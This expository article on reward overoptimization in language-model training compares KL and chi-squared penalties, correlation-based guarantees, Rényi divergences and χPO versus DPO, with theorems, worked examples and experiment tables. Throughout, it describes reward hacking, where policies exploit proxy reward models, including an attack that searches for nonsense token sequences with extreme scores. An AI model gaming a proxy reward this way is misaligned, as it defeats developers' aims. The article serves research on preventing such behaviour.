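E0[(w − 1)·V] = Cov0(U, V)/(2β).

With a chi-squared penalty, true reward rises whenever it is positively correlated with the proxy under the reference model, even if the proxy's errors have heavy tails or depend on quality. A KL penalty does not guarantee this. In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.94, yet optimizing with a KL penalty at β = 0.5 lowered true reward.

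### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this idea into a bound that holds for every policy. The paper argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behavior they have in mind, and it requires a proxy to have a correlation r > 0 with the true reward under a reference policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition excludes cases like training on −V, which is not a reasonable proxy.

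To derive their bound, subtract from each reward its average under the reference model and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results Z_U and Z_V. Both have variance 1 and their correlation is r, so the variance of Z_U − r·Z_V is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

E_π[Z_U] − r·E_π[Z_V] ≤ √( (1 − r²)·χ² ),

which rearranges to

E_π[Z_V] ≥ ( E_π[Z_U] − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ) / r.

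The left side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. If the proxy gain exceeds the square-root term, true reward must have risen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximizing E_π[U] − σ_U·√(1 − r²)·√χ², where σ_U is the proxy's standard deviation. This penalty uses the square root of χ² rather than χ² itself.

The bound can be exact. Let V have a standard deviation of 1, and let the reward model overrate a randomly chosen one in a million responses by 100. The error's variance is 0.01, so the correlation r is 0.995. A policy that gives only the overrated responses has a standardized proxy gain of 99.5 and a χ² of about one million, and √((1 − r²)·χ²) is also 99.5. The guaranteed gain is therefore zero, and so is the actual gain in true reward. Even a correlation this high does not by itself ensure that optimizing the proxy raises true reward.

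The guaranteed gain is at most √χ²·(1 − √(1 − r²))/r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². This maximum increases with r, so a better proxy allows a larger guarantee even though the bound divides by r.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the result by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with r. One can write Z_V as r·Z_U + √(1 − r²)·W, where W has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. If a policy has a standardized proxy gain g, then g² of its χ² went into moving the proxy, leaving χ² − g² with which to move W. So

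E_π[Z_V] ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

A policy that reweights responses linearly in the proxy has g² = χ², so the last term vanishes and the true gain is exactly r·g. With r = ½, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5·√χ², compared with 0.27·√χ² under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. Both bounds become positive when g exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²). For either bound to be positive, a policy must achieve 87% of the largest proxy gain that its χ² allows if r = ½, and 44% if r = 0.9.

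Policies trained with a KL penalty can fall far short of passing the χ² test. In the worked case with normal distributions, where r was 0.45, the best policy at a KL divergence of 8 nats raised the proxy by 4 standard deviations and true reward by 1.8 standard deviations. It would need a proxy gain of about 2,670 standard deviations to pass. Failing the test doesn't mean true reward has fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r below 1, there are cases where some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy makes their bound positive. In their examples, much of the proxy's variation is between situations the policy can't choose, just as a chatbot can't choose its prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards removes this variation and solves the problem there. But r must then be the correlation within prompts, which can be lower than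 the overall correlation because a reward model can score easy prompts above hard ones without scoring good answers above bad ones.

A developer can estimate a lower bound on r from the reward model's error. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 1 − ε if the reward model's mean squared error over reference responses is at most ε times the true reward's variance. Checking this condition requires measurements of true reward.

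### Actions and the situations they lead to

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference policy's actions and still cause a bad outcome. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example of a simulated diabetes patient, a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and after many steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

They therefore measure χ² between occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They prove that penalizing differences between action distributions can't replace this, whatever common divergence or scaling one uses.

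The proof uses an environment where the agent can move permanently from a good state to a bad state that the proxy overrates. Suppose the reference policy makes this move in 0.1% of steps and the trained policy makes it in 0.2%, with a discount factor of 0.999. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is about 0.0004 nats, but the trained policy spends a third more time in the bad state. With a longer horizon, an even smaller change in actions can do the same harm.

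The two kinds of divergence are equal for a chatbot that answers one prompt with one response, if the whole response counts as a single action. They can differ when a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because its actions affect what it sees next.

### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, each with a proxy that unregularized training exploits:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car stopped on the on-ramp forever so that highway traffic could flow freely.
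- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- For the diabetes patient, the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin over health.
- For a chatbot based on Pythia 1.4B, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the "true" reward was one with 8 billion.
- In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered.

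The table shows median true reward over five runs, using the penalty coefficient that worked best for each method. The occupancy rows show the better of two results, one from counting states only and the other from counting states with actions. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
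| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as actions | 7.07 |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

Switching from actions to occupancy made a large difference for glucose and a clear one for the pandemic. Switching from KL to χ² mattered much less. KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulation, and χ² had a big advantage only in the grid world. (The paper's full results include a better KL run there, at 7.62, which still falls well short of 9.17.)

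For the chatbot, the better argument for χ² is that it was easier to tune. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. Every χ² coefficient they tried from 0.0008 to 0.08 beat the reference model, but the only KL coefficients that did were 0.025 and 0.08, and a KL coefficient of 0.008 lowered the score to 12.73. They also had GPT-4o mini compare the best models' responses with the reference model's. The median win rate was 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL, so neither model improved much. But the five χ² runs all had win rates between 52% and 54%, while one KL run fell to 12%.

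The experiments don't test the theorem exactly. The chatbot's penalty was proportional to χ² rather than to its square root. In the other settings, a second network estimated the density ratios, and Laidlaw and colleagues capped each estimate's effect on the reward because training crashed without a cap. The cap also limits the penalty for very large ratios, where χ² differs most from KL.

Liu and colleagues report that training against the worst correlated reward gave better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments.

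### Stricter and looser divergences

Rényi divergences connect KL and χ². For an order α above 1,

D_α(π‖π0) = log( E0[w^α] ) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, D_α approaches KL, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). It never decreases as α increases. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives for any f

E_π[|f|] ≤ exp( D_α·(α − 1)/α ) · ( E0[|f|^k] )^(1/k), where k = α/(α − 1).

If f is the reward error minus its average under the reference policy, a limit on D_α limits inflation when the error's k-th moment is finite. Errors whose tails fall like 1/x^a have a finite k-th moment if a is greater than k.

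| Divergence | What the error needs | Power-law tails covered |
|---|---|---|
| KL (α → 1) | a finite exponential moment | none |
| α = 1.5 | a finite third moment | a above 3 |
| α = 2, equivalent to χ² | a finite variance | a above 2 |
| α = 4 | a finite moment of order 4/3 | a above 4/3 |
| α → ∞, the largest log w | a finite mean | a above 1 |

A bound on the divergence of order 4 would rule out the policies that a χ² bound allowed when the tail was 1/x^1.5. At t = 10⁸, E0[w⁴] is about (10⁻⁷)⁴/(10⁻¹²)³ = 10⁸, so D_4 is 6.1 nats, and at t = 10¹² it is 7.7. But raising the order doesn't increase the divergence of every bad policy. If a policy gives only responses from a set with reference probability p, in their original proportions, its divergence is log(1/p) at every order, including order 1, which is KL.

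Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that maximizes reward within a budget on D_α. Its density ratio is proportional to max(0, U − τ)^(1/(α − 1)), which is linear at α = 2 and a square root at α = 3. High scores have less influence than under a KL penalty because the ratio grows like a power of the score instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues say that the truncation limits the influence of extreme rewards, but it removes only low-scoring responses.

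Their Theorem 5.2 covers every level of their tail scale θ, including heavy tails, for which θ is below 1. For every policy, the gain in average reward is at most

C·( 2^(1/θ)·(D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C is the scale of the reward and c depends on α and θ. A budget on D_α therefore puts a ceiling on the proxy reward. The ceiling grows only as a power of D_α, and so as a power of log(1 + χ²) when α = 2, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows like √χ².

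The constants make this advantage hard to use. For θ = ½ and α = 2, the theorem requires c to be at least log 9,217, or 9.1. The bound is then about 335·C even for a policy identical to the reference model. The reward's standard deviation is at most 4.9·C, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter bound until χ² passes roughly 100,000. Cauchy–Schwarz also covers Pareto errors with a finite variance, which the theorem doesn't.

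Theorem 5.3 applies the same bound to best-of-n sampling. At order 2 it gives 1 + χ² ≤ n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n. Combined with Cauchy–Schwarz, this shows that best-of-16 can't lower true reward by more than 2.7 standard deviations, for any reward model. The earlier trick of returning the best of n samples with probability 1/log n has a KL of at most 1 nat, but its χ² is about 10 for n = 1,000 and about 2,600 for n = 1 million.

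These guarantees apply to a budget on D_α, but not to a penalty of β·D_α. With the Pareto scores, a policy that gives only responses scoring above t = 1,000 has an average score of 1,500 and a divergence of log(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, at every order. As t rises, the average grows like t but the penalty only like log t, so the penalized objective has no upper bound for any β. A penalty on χ² itself avoids this, because χ² is almost a billion at t = 1,000.

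### Training on heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of β·D_α in their experiments, with β = 1 throughout. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 1,500 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model provided the proxy reward, and a stronger one provided the gold reward.

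Common reward models look light-tailed, so the experiments made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power κ while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The experiments covered κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10, and divergence orders from 1 (KL) to 10.

When κ was above 1, the proxy reward kept rising under the KL penalty while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and usually leveled off. With the unmodified reward, there was no such clear collapse under the KL penalty.

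The results suggest that higher orders can make training more stable, but they don't rule out that KL would do as well with a larger coefficient. For the same policy and β, a higher-order penalty is at least as large as the KL penalty, so the comparison changes the penalty's strength as well as its order. With β = 1, a penalty of any order is tiny next to rewards in the thousands, so the difference probably comes from the path training took rather than from the optimal policies. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward and again found stable gold rewards, but they list only orders of 2 and above, so there is no KL run for comparison.

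Their last experiment used a reward model's own weaknesses instead of an artificial tail. It builds on TOMPA, an attack that searches for token sequences with abnormally high scores, even if they make no sense as text. A Qwen model wrote responses to 5,000 prompts, and the researchers passed its token IDs, without the prompt, directly to a Llama-based reward model with a different vocabulary. The reward model therefore scored different text from what the Qwen model had written. The gold reward was the score that a separate reward model gave to the text decoded with the Llama vocabulary.

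With the KL penalty, the target reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With orders 2 and 4, both rewards rose and then leveled off. The upper tail of the target reward was also lighter with these orders, especially with order 4. This is better evidence that training can reach extreme scores in a real reward model than the artificial tails were, but the mismatched vocabularies make it unlike ordinary chatbot training. Here too, β was 1 for every order, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength.

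## How does chi-squared preference optimization work, and what is proved about it?

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does, but its penalty combines χ² with KL. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove that with enough comparisons, the trained model earns nearly as much true reward as any policy that the reference model's responses cover well. The proof depends on the χ² part of the penalty and doesn't work for DPO.

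### Errors from too little data

Huang and colleagues, who first posted their paper in July 2024, study offline training, in which developers have only a fixed set of n comparisons. For each comparison, the reference model writes two responses to a prompt and a labeler picks one. The true reward, V, lies between 0 and a maximum, Rmax, and the labeler prefers response a to response b with probability σ(V(a) − V(b)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which the usual loss for reward models also assumes.

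The learned reward is wrong because there are too few comparisons. If none of them includes a certain response, its score depends on how the network generalizes from other responses. Heavy tails don't contribute to this problem, since true reward is bounded.

Labeling the trained model's own responses during training would reduce overoptimization, but it's expensive and often impractical. Huang and colleagues therefore ask whether a fixed dataset contains too little information to prevent overoptimization, or whether existing methods use that information badly. Earlier theory of offline reinforcement learning suggested the second. Its methods use pessimism, which means scoring a policy lower when the data provide less information about its reward. But Huang and colleagues consider those methods either too hard to run on a large language model or dependent on unrealistic assumptions.

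### How DPO turns a policy into a reward

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a proxy reward U satisfies

U(y) = β·log w(y) + β·log Z.

DPO uses this equation in reverse. Any policy that can give every response the reference model can give is the optimal policy for the reward β·log w, so the policy can serve as its own reward model. Now put this reward into the loss for reward models. The term β·log Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, and training minimizes the average of

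−log σ( β·log w(preferred) − β·log w(other) ).

This is an ordinary classification loss, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters only through the reference model's probabilities in w, so the loss has no explicit penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, left open how overoptimization would show up with this method and asked whether a slight decline in one of its experiments was an example. Later experiments, described above, found that DPO does overoptimize.

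The logarithm can require extreme changes in probability. To represent a one-point difference in reward at β = 0.1, DPO must make w about 22,000 times as large for the better response as for the worse one.

### Why χPO needs both divergences

To build a similar method for χ², one has to recover the reward from the optimal policy again. Consider any penalty of the form β·E0[f(w)], where f is a convex function. For every response that the optimal policy gives,

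U(y) = β·f′(w(y)) + c,

where c is the same for all responses to a prompt. If this were false for two responses, moving a little probability from one to the other would improve the penalized reward. For KL, f(w) is w·log w and f′(w) is log w + 1, which leads back to DPO. Huang and colleagues use half of χ², for which f(w) is ½(w − 1)² and f′(w) is w − 1.

With χ² alone, however, the optimal policy can set the probability of a low-scoring response to exactly zero, and the equation doesn't apply to that response. In the three-response example, the policy under the χ² penalty at β = 0.15 gave probability zero to the adequate summary A, which had a score of 1. Any score up to 1.01 would have led to the same policy, so the policy doesn't determine A's score.

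Huang and colleagues solve this by adding a KL term. The penalty becomes β·(½χ² + KL), and f′(w) becomes

φ(w) = w + log w.

As w approaches zero, log w falls without limit, so the optimal policy never reduces a response's probability to zero. The function φ also takes every real value exactly once, so ratios can be converted to rewards and back.

At β = 0.3, which gives χ² the same weight as before, the mixed penalty assigns 32% of the probability to A, 67% to the good summary B, and 1% to the junk summary. The ratios are 0.46 for A and 2.23 for B. Their values of φ differ by 3.33, which multiplied by 0.3 gives the one-point difference in score. The average true reward is 1.65, compared with a maximum of about 1.49 under any KL penalty.

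Putting φ into the loss gives χPO, which minimizes the average of

−log σ( clip[ β·φ(w(preferred)) − β·φ(w(other)) ] ).

The clip function limits values to the range from −2Rmax to 2Rmax. True rewards never differ by more than Rmax, so clipping doesn't affect the correct answer. Apart from the clipping, the only difference from DPO is the extra w outside the logarithm, which is why Huang and colleagues describe χPO as a one-line change. For a language model, w is the ratio for a complete response, which is the product of the ratios for its tokens.

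The KL term can have a much smaller weight than the χ² term. If φ(w) = w + γ·log w, the guarantee has the same form for any 0 < γ ≤ 1, and only the constants change slightly. The protection therefore comes from the χ² term, and the KL term is included because it makes the conversion possible.

### How much more likely a response can become

At β = 0.1, χPO can represent a one-point reward difference with much smaller probability changes than DPO. If the worse response keeps its original probability, then w = 1 and φ(w) = 1. The better response then needs φ(w) = 11, which means its probability must rise to about 8.8 times its original value.

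For any reward between 0 and Rmax, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty makes a response at most 1 + Rmax/β times as likely as the reference model does. This follows from averaging the equation U = β·φ(w) + c over the reference model's responses. The average of w is 1 and the average of log w is at most 0, so the average of U is at most β + c. Since U is never negative, c is at least −β. U is also at most Rmax, so φ(w) is at most 1 + Rmax/β. When w is above 1, log w is positive, so w is smaller than φ(w) and obeys the same bound.

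Under a KL penalty, the ratio can come close to exp(Rmax/β). The table compares the two limits for Rmax = 1.

| β | Largest ratio, KL penalty | Largest ratio, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 21 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

In the earlier example, the reference model gives a worthless kind of response once in a million times, and the reward model gives it the maximum score of 1. At β = 0.05, this kind of response made up 99.8% of the trained model's responses with a KL penalty, but it can make up at most 21 in a million with the mixed penalty.

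The comparison slightly favors the mixed penalty, because for ratios near 1 that penalty acts like a KL penalty with twice the coefficient. But halving β to correct for this raises the limit to only 41 in a million.

The mixed penalty does much less to prevent responses from becoming rarer than to prevent them from becoming more common. Under either the mixed penalty or KL alone, a low-scoring response's probability can fall to roughly exp(−Rmax/β) times its value under the reference model, which is 1 in 22,000 when Rmax = 1 and β = 0.1.

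### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

Limiting the ratios doesn't by itself show that the trained policy is good, so Huang and colleagues compare its true reward with that of a comparator, π*, which can be any policy one would like to match. The number of preference comparisons needed to match π* depends on the coverage coefficient, the average of w under a policy.

In the three-response example, a policy that always gives the good summary has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.299, or about 3.3, and one that always gives the junk summary has a coefficient of 1,000. Under an all-policy guarantee, the required number of comparisons grows with the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce, which here is 1,000. Under a single-policy guarantee, it grows only with the comparator's coefficient, C*, which is about 3.3 if the comparator is the policy that always gives the good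 summary.

For language models the difference is enormous. If the reference model produces some junk string with probability e^(−1000), a policy that always produces it has a coefficient of e^1000, and an all-policy guarantee would require more comparisons than anyone could collect.

An all-policy guarantee is also weak evidence of robustness, because even a method that maximizes the learned reward without any penalty can have one. Such a guarantee requires data rich enough to rule out every bad policy. A single-policy guarantee holds even when the data have large gaps, which is why Huang and colleagues call it the gold standard for offline learning. It also means that the trained model can't be much worse than the reference model, given a reasonable number of comparisons, because the reference model has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible.

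A single-policy guarantee doesn't ensure that training finds the best possible policy. If the best responses are too rare to appear in the comparisons, no method can reliably identify them from the data.

### The main theorem

Theorem 3.1 gives χPO a single-policy guarantee under two assumptions about Π, the set of policies that the network can represent:

- Π contains the policy that would be optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
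- For every policy in Π and any two responses to the same prompt, the values of β·φ(w) differ by at most B. The paper writes Vmax for this number.

Let π̂ be the policy that χPO produces, and let |Π| be the number of policies in Π. With probability at least 1 − δ over the comparisons, the following holds for every comparator π* at once, up to constant factors:

E_π*[V] − E_π̂[V] ≤ s·√C* + β·C* + s²/β,

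where s = B·e^(2Rmax)·√( log(|Π|/δ)/n ).

The left side is the shortfall in true reward relative to π*. The number s measures how precisely the comparisons determine the reward, and it falls like 1/√n. It grows slowly with the number of policies, and Huang and colleagues note that standard methods extend the result to infinite sets of policies.

The exponential factor in s comes from the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, labelers choose a response that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time, and one that is 6 points better 99.8% of the time. It takes many comparisons to tell these two cases apart, so the size of a large difference is hard to estimate from the data.

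Setting β = s/√C* makes each of the three terms equal to s·√C*. The shortfall is then proportional to √(C*/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping it the same against a comparator with ten times the coverage coefficient takes ten times as many.

This choice of β depends on the comparator. Setting β = s doesn't require knowing C* and gives a bound of roughly s·C*, which holds for all comparators but is weaker by a factor of √C*. For the policy that always gives the good summary, that factor is only 1.8. When a set of bounded reward models defines Π, a corollary shows that some single β achieves the better rate for every comparator. But that β depends on the unknown true reward, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from data.

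### How the proof works

The proof treats the trained policy as a reward model. The policy's implied reward, U = β·φ(w), is the proxy reward in χPO, and its error is X = U − V. Adding a constant to U has no effect because the comparisons depend only on differences in U.

The implied reward is accurate on average for the reference model's responses. Training picks the policy whose implied reward best predicts the labelers' choices, and standard results for this kind of fitting show that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. Huang and colleagues convert these probabilities into rewards and show that, for two responses from the reference model, the average squared error in the difference between their clipped rewards is at most ε², where ε is proportional to Rmax·e^(2Rmax)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

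The trained policy may give quite different responses, so the proof must also bound the error under other policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any policy's average clipped error is at most ε·√C, where C is 1 + χ² for that policy.

The actual implied rewards aren't clipped, so the proof must also allow for larger errors. A difference that reaches the clipping limit of 2Rmax must be wrong by at least Rmax, because true differences never exceed Rmax. On the reference model's responses, this can happen for at most a fraction ε²/Rmax² of pairs, and the implied difference is then at most B. Accounting for these cases multiplies the bound by at most 2B/Rmax. Apart from constants, the inflation of the proxy reward, E_π[X] − E0[X], is therefore at most s·√C.

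This bound would be enough for an all-policy guarantee, but training might choose a policy with a very large C. To rule out harm from such a policy, Huang and colleagues show that π̂ maximizes

E_π[U] − β·(½χ² + KL)

for its own implied reward U. The optimality condition was U = β·f′(w) + c, and the implied reward meets it exactly, with c = 0. So although χPO's loss has no explicit penalty, the policy it produces is the solution to a penalized problem.

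It follows that π̂ does at least as well as π* on this objective. Write Ĉ for the trained policy's coverage coefficient. Rearranging gives

E_π*[V] − E_π̂[V] ≤ ( s·√C* + penalty on π* ) + ( s·√Ĉ − penalty on π̂ ).

The first bracket covers the ways in which training can undervalue the comparator. The implied reward may be too low for it, by at most s·√C*, and the penalty counts against it too. Because KL is at most χ², that penalty is at most 1.5·β·C*. (The preprint's proof assumes that KL is at most half of χ². This is false for a policy that always gives one of two equally likely responses, where KL is 0.69 and half of χ² is 0.5. Correcting it changes only a constant.)

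The second bracket covers overoptimization. The implied reward may be too high for π̂ by at most s·√Ĉ, but the penalty on π̂ is at least (β/2)·(Ĉ − 1), so the penalty eventually exceeds the possible error as Ĉ grows. The largest value of s·√Ĉ − (β/2)·Ĉ is s²/(2β), at √Ĉ = s/β. The bound therefore doesn't depend on Ĉ, which makes the guarantee a single-policy one.

### The tradeoff between bias and overoptimization

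Adding the pieces gives the bound s·√C* + 1.5·β·C* + s²/(2β). The second term is the bias, which grows with β because a strong penalty holds the policy back from good responses as well as bad ones. The third is the overoptimization term, which grows as β falls. The table shows the bound for an invented case with true rewards between 0 and 1, s = 0.02 and C* = 4.

| β | Error on the comparator | Bias | Overoptimization | Total |
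|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.0006 | 2 | 2.04 |

The bound is smallest, at about 0.11, when β is 0.0058. In the last row it is larger than the whole range of true reward, so it guarantees nothing. A moderate error in β raises the bound only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12 when β is nearly twice the best value.

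### Why the argument fails for KL

Most of the proof also works for DPO, with log w in place of φ(w). DPO's policy is optimal for its own implied reward under a KL penalty, and that reward can still be inflated by as much as s·√Ĉ. But the penalty on π̂ is β·KL, which is at most β·log Ĉ. Since √Ĉ eventually outgrows any multiple of log Ĉ, the penalty can't cancel inflation that large when Ĉ is large.

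If s = 0.02 and β = 0.1 as before, and the trained policy has a coverage coefficient of 2,500, the bound allows inflation of 0.02 × √2,500 = 1, which is the whole range of true reward. The KL penalty is at most 0.1 × log 2,500, or 0.78, and can be far lower if the policy gives the unusual responses only occasionally. The χ² part of χPO's penalty would be about 125, so χPO would never select this policy unless its implied reward were extremely high.

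A larger β would limit DPO's ratios but add substantial bias. With Rmax = 1 and a million comparisons, keeping every ratio below a million requires a β of about 1/log(1,000,000), or 0.072. χPO can use a β of 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, and its largest ratio is still only about 1,000. With a trillion comparisons, DPO's β would fall only to 0.036, while χPO's would fall to 0.000001, so DPO's bias shrinks much more slowly as the data grow.

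Huang and colleagues construct problems in which DPO does badly at every β. These examples are needed to show that DPO itself can fail, because when one proof fails, a different argument might still succeed.

The theorem's second assumption limits the ratios of every policy in Π to roughly B/β, which means that the data cover all of them to some extent. Huang and colleagues argue that χPO loses nothing from this limit, even though the assumption might seem to account for most of the guarantee. The policy χPO aims for has ratios of at most 1 + Rmax/β, so one could remove every policy beyond the limit from Π and still keep the target. One can't do the same for DPO, because its target may need ratios close to exp(Rmax/β).

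The limit also isn't enough to prove the theorem's rate. If Ĉ could be as large as B/β and nothing canceled the error, the shortfall would shrink like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), even with the best β. Cutting it to a tenth would then take 1,000 times as many comparisons instead of 100 times.

### The same penalty with a separate reward model

The protection also holds when the reward model is trained separately, without DPO's shortcut. Huang and colleagues analyze χ²-RLHF, which first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy against it, for example with PPO. This method doesn't need to recover a reward from the policy, so it can leave out the KL term.

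It does need a modified χ² penalty, β·E_π[w/(1 + η·w)], where η is a small positive number. The average in this penalty cannot exceed 1/η, whereas the ordinary average of w has no such limit. Without this change, a few very large ratios could distort the penalty when developers estimate it from a limited number of prompts.

The resulting guarantee has the same three terms as Theorem 3.1, but Rmax replaces B and the number of possible reward models replaces the number of policies. It also has a term for imperfect optimization and another that shrinks as the number of extra prompts grows. These prompts need no labels, so they are cheap to collect. The method no longer needs the assumption about B, but it requires one of the possible reward models to be exactly right.

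### Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO

In 2024, three groups of researchers proposed a different remedy, which adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to DPO. The term, α·β·E0[log π(y)], favors policies that keep the reference model's responses likely, and α sets its weight.

Like χPO, this method is based on pessimism. Ideally, it would choose the policy that does best under the least favorable reward that still fits the comparisons. That is hard to compute for a language model, so the method reverses the order and searches for the least favorable reward while letting the policy adapt to each candidate reward. The best policy for a given reward under a KL penalty has a known formula, and substituting it produces DPO's loss plus the SFT term.

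Reversing the order is safe if the set of candidate rewards is convex, meaning that any average of two candidates is also a candidate. The set of rewards that a neural network can represent isn't convex in general. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, DPO with the SFT term can lose its single-policy guarantee.

For any number of comparisons n, one can construct a problem with two candidate rewards that differ only on two rare responses. One reward assigns 1 to the first response and 0 to the second, and the other reverses these scores. With probability at least 6%, the data contain neither response, so both rewards fit the comparisons equally well.

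The SFT term can't distinguish the two candidates either, because the reference model gives the two rare responses equally often, so the candidates' policies get the same credit for any α. If the method picks the wrong candidate, it favors the worthless response. A convex set would also include the average of the two candidates, which gives both rare responses a score of ½ and would let the method hedge.

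When the method picks wrongly, its true reward falls short of that of a comparator that gives each response at most twice the probability the reference model does. If β is at most 1/(2·log n), the shortfall is at least 1/16. If β is larger, the shortfall is at least log 2/(16·log n), which is 0.0031 for n = one million comparisons and 0.0016 for a trillion. On the same problems, χPO's guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, so it becomes a thousand times smaller between a million comparisons and a trillion.

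## Does χPO do better than DPO?

On the one task where Huang and colleagues compared them, χPO did far better than DPO when the penalty was weak and training was long. The two methods did about equally well at their best settings. A small constructed example shows why χPO should be less sensitive to these settings.

### Four responses and a wrong guess

The example has one prompt and four possible responses. Here it is with n = 100 comparisons in the training data.

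| Response | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | ½ | ½ |
| Rare and excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and worthless | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier problem for DPO with an SFT term, training can choose between only two candidate rewards, which swap the scores of the two rare responses. It can't distinguish them if neither response appears in the data. With 200 responses in the data, this happens with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Suppose it does, and training picks the wrong candidate, shown in the last column. No method could identify the excellent response from these data, so the fair comparison is with a policy that always gives the safe response and earns ½.

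DPO's policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/β). At β = 1/(2·log 100), or about 0.109, that factor is 100 for a score of ½ and 10,000 for a score of 1. The resulting weights are 50 for the safe response, 50 for the worthless rare one, and 0.495 for the other two together. The policy gives the worthless response about half the time, so the policy's true reward is 0.25 below the comparator's.

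For χPO, the density ratio w for a response with score U solves w + log w = (U − c)/β, where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1, solving numerically gives c = 0.251. For scores of 1, ½ and 0, the right-hand side is then 7.49, 2.49 and −2.51, and w is 5.74, 1.87 and 0.076. Multiplying these ratios by the reference probabilities gives 93.4% for the safe response and 2.9% for the worthless rare one, so the shortfall is only 0.033.

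The same calculation for other values of β gives the following table.

| β | DPO, share of worthless rare response | DPO, shortfall | χPO, share of worthless rare response | χPO, shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 8.1% | 0.082 | 1.5% | 0.118 |
| 0.15 | 21% | 0.120 | 2.1% | 0.073 |
| 0.109 | 50% | 0.251 | 2.7% | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.299 | 2.9% | 0.033 |
| 0.07 | 93% | 0.463 | 3.8% | 0.022 |
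| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.498 | 5.1% | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.500 | 24% | 0.120 |

DPO does best at β ≈ 0.22 and χPO at β ≈ 0.07. With each at its best β, χPO's shortfall is about a quarter of DPO's. Halving β from its best value lowers DPO's true reward by about 0.16, while χPO loses less than 0.1 even when β is a seventh of its best value. Above β ≈ 0.18, DPO does better, because χPO's stronger penalty leaves too much probability on the filler.

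The example also reproduces a side effect that researchers have seen in real DPO training, where preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. At β = 0.1, DPO lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 40% and nearly eliminates the filler, so every response in the data loses probability to a response that never appears in the data. χPO raises the probability of the safe response to 93%.

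As Huang and colleagues say, no β lets DPO match χPO in this example. With 10,000 comparisons, DPO's shortfall is about 0.01 even with the best β, compared with 0.0003 for χPO. But DPO's shortfall at the best β still shrinks roughly like 1/√n, which is as fast as the paper's theorem guarantees for χPO.

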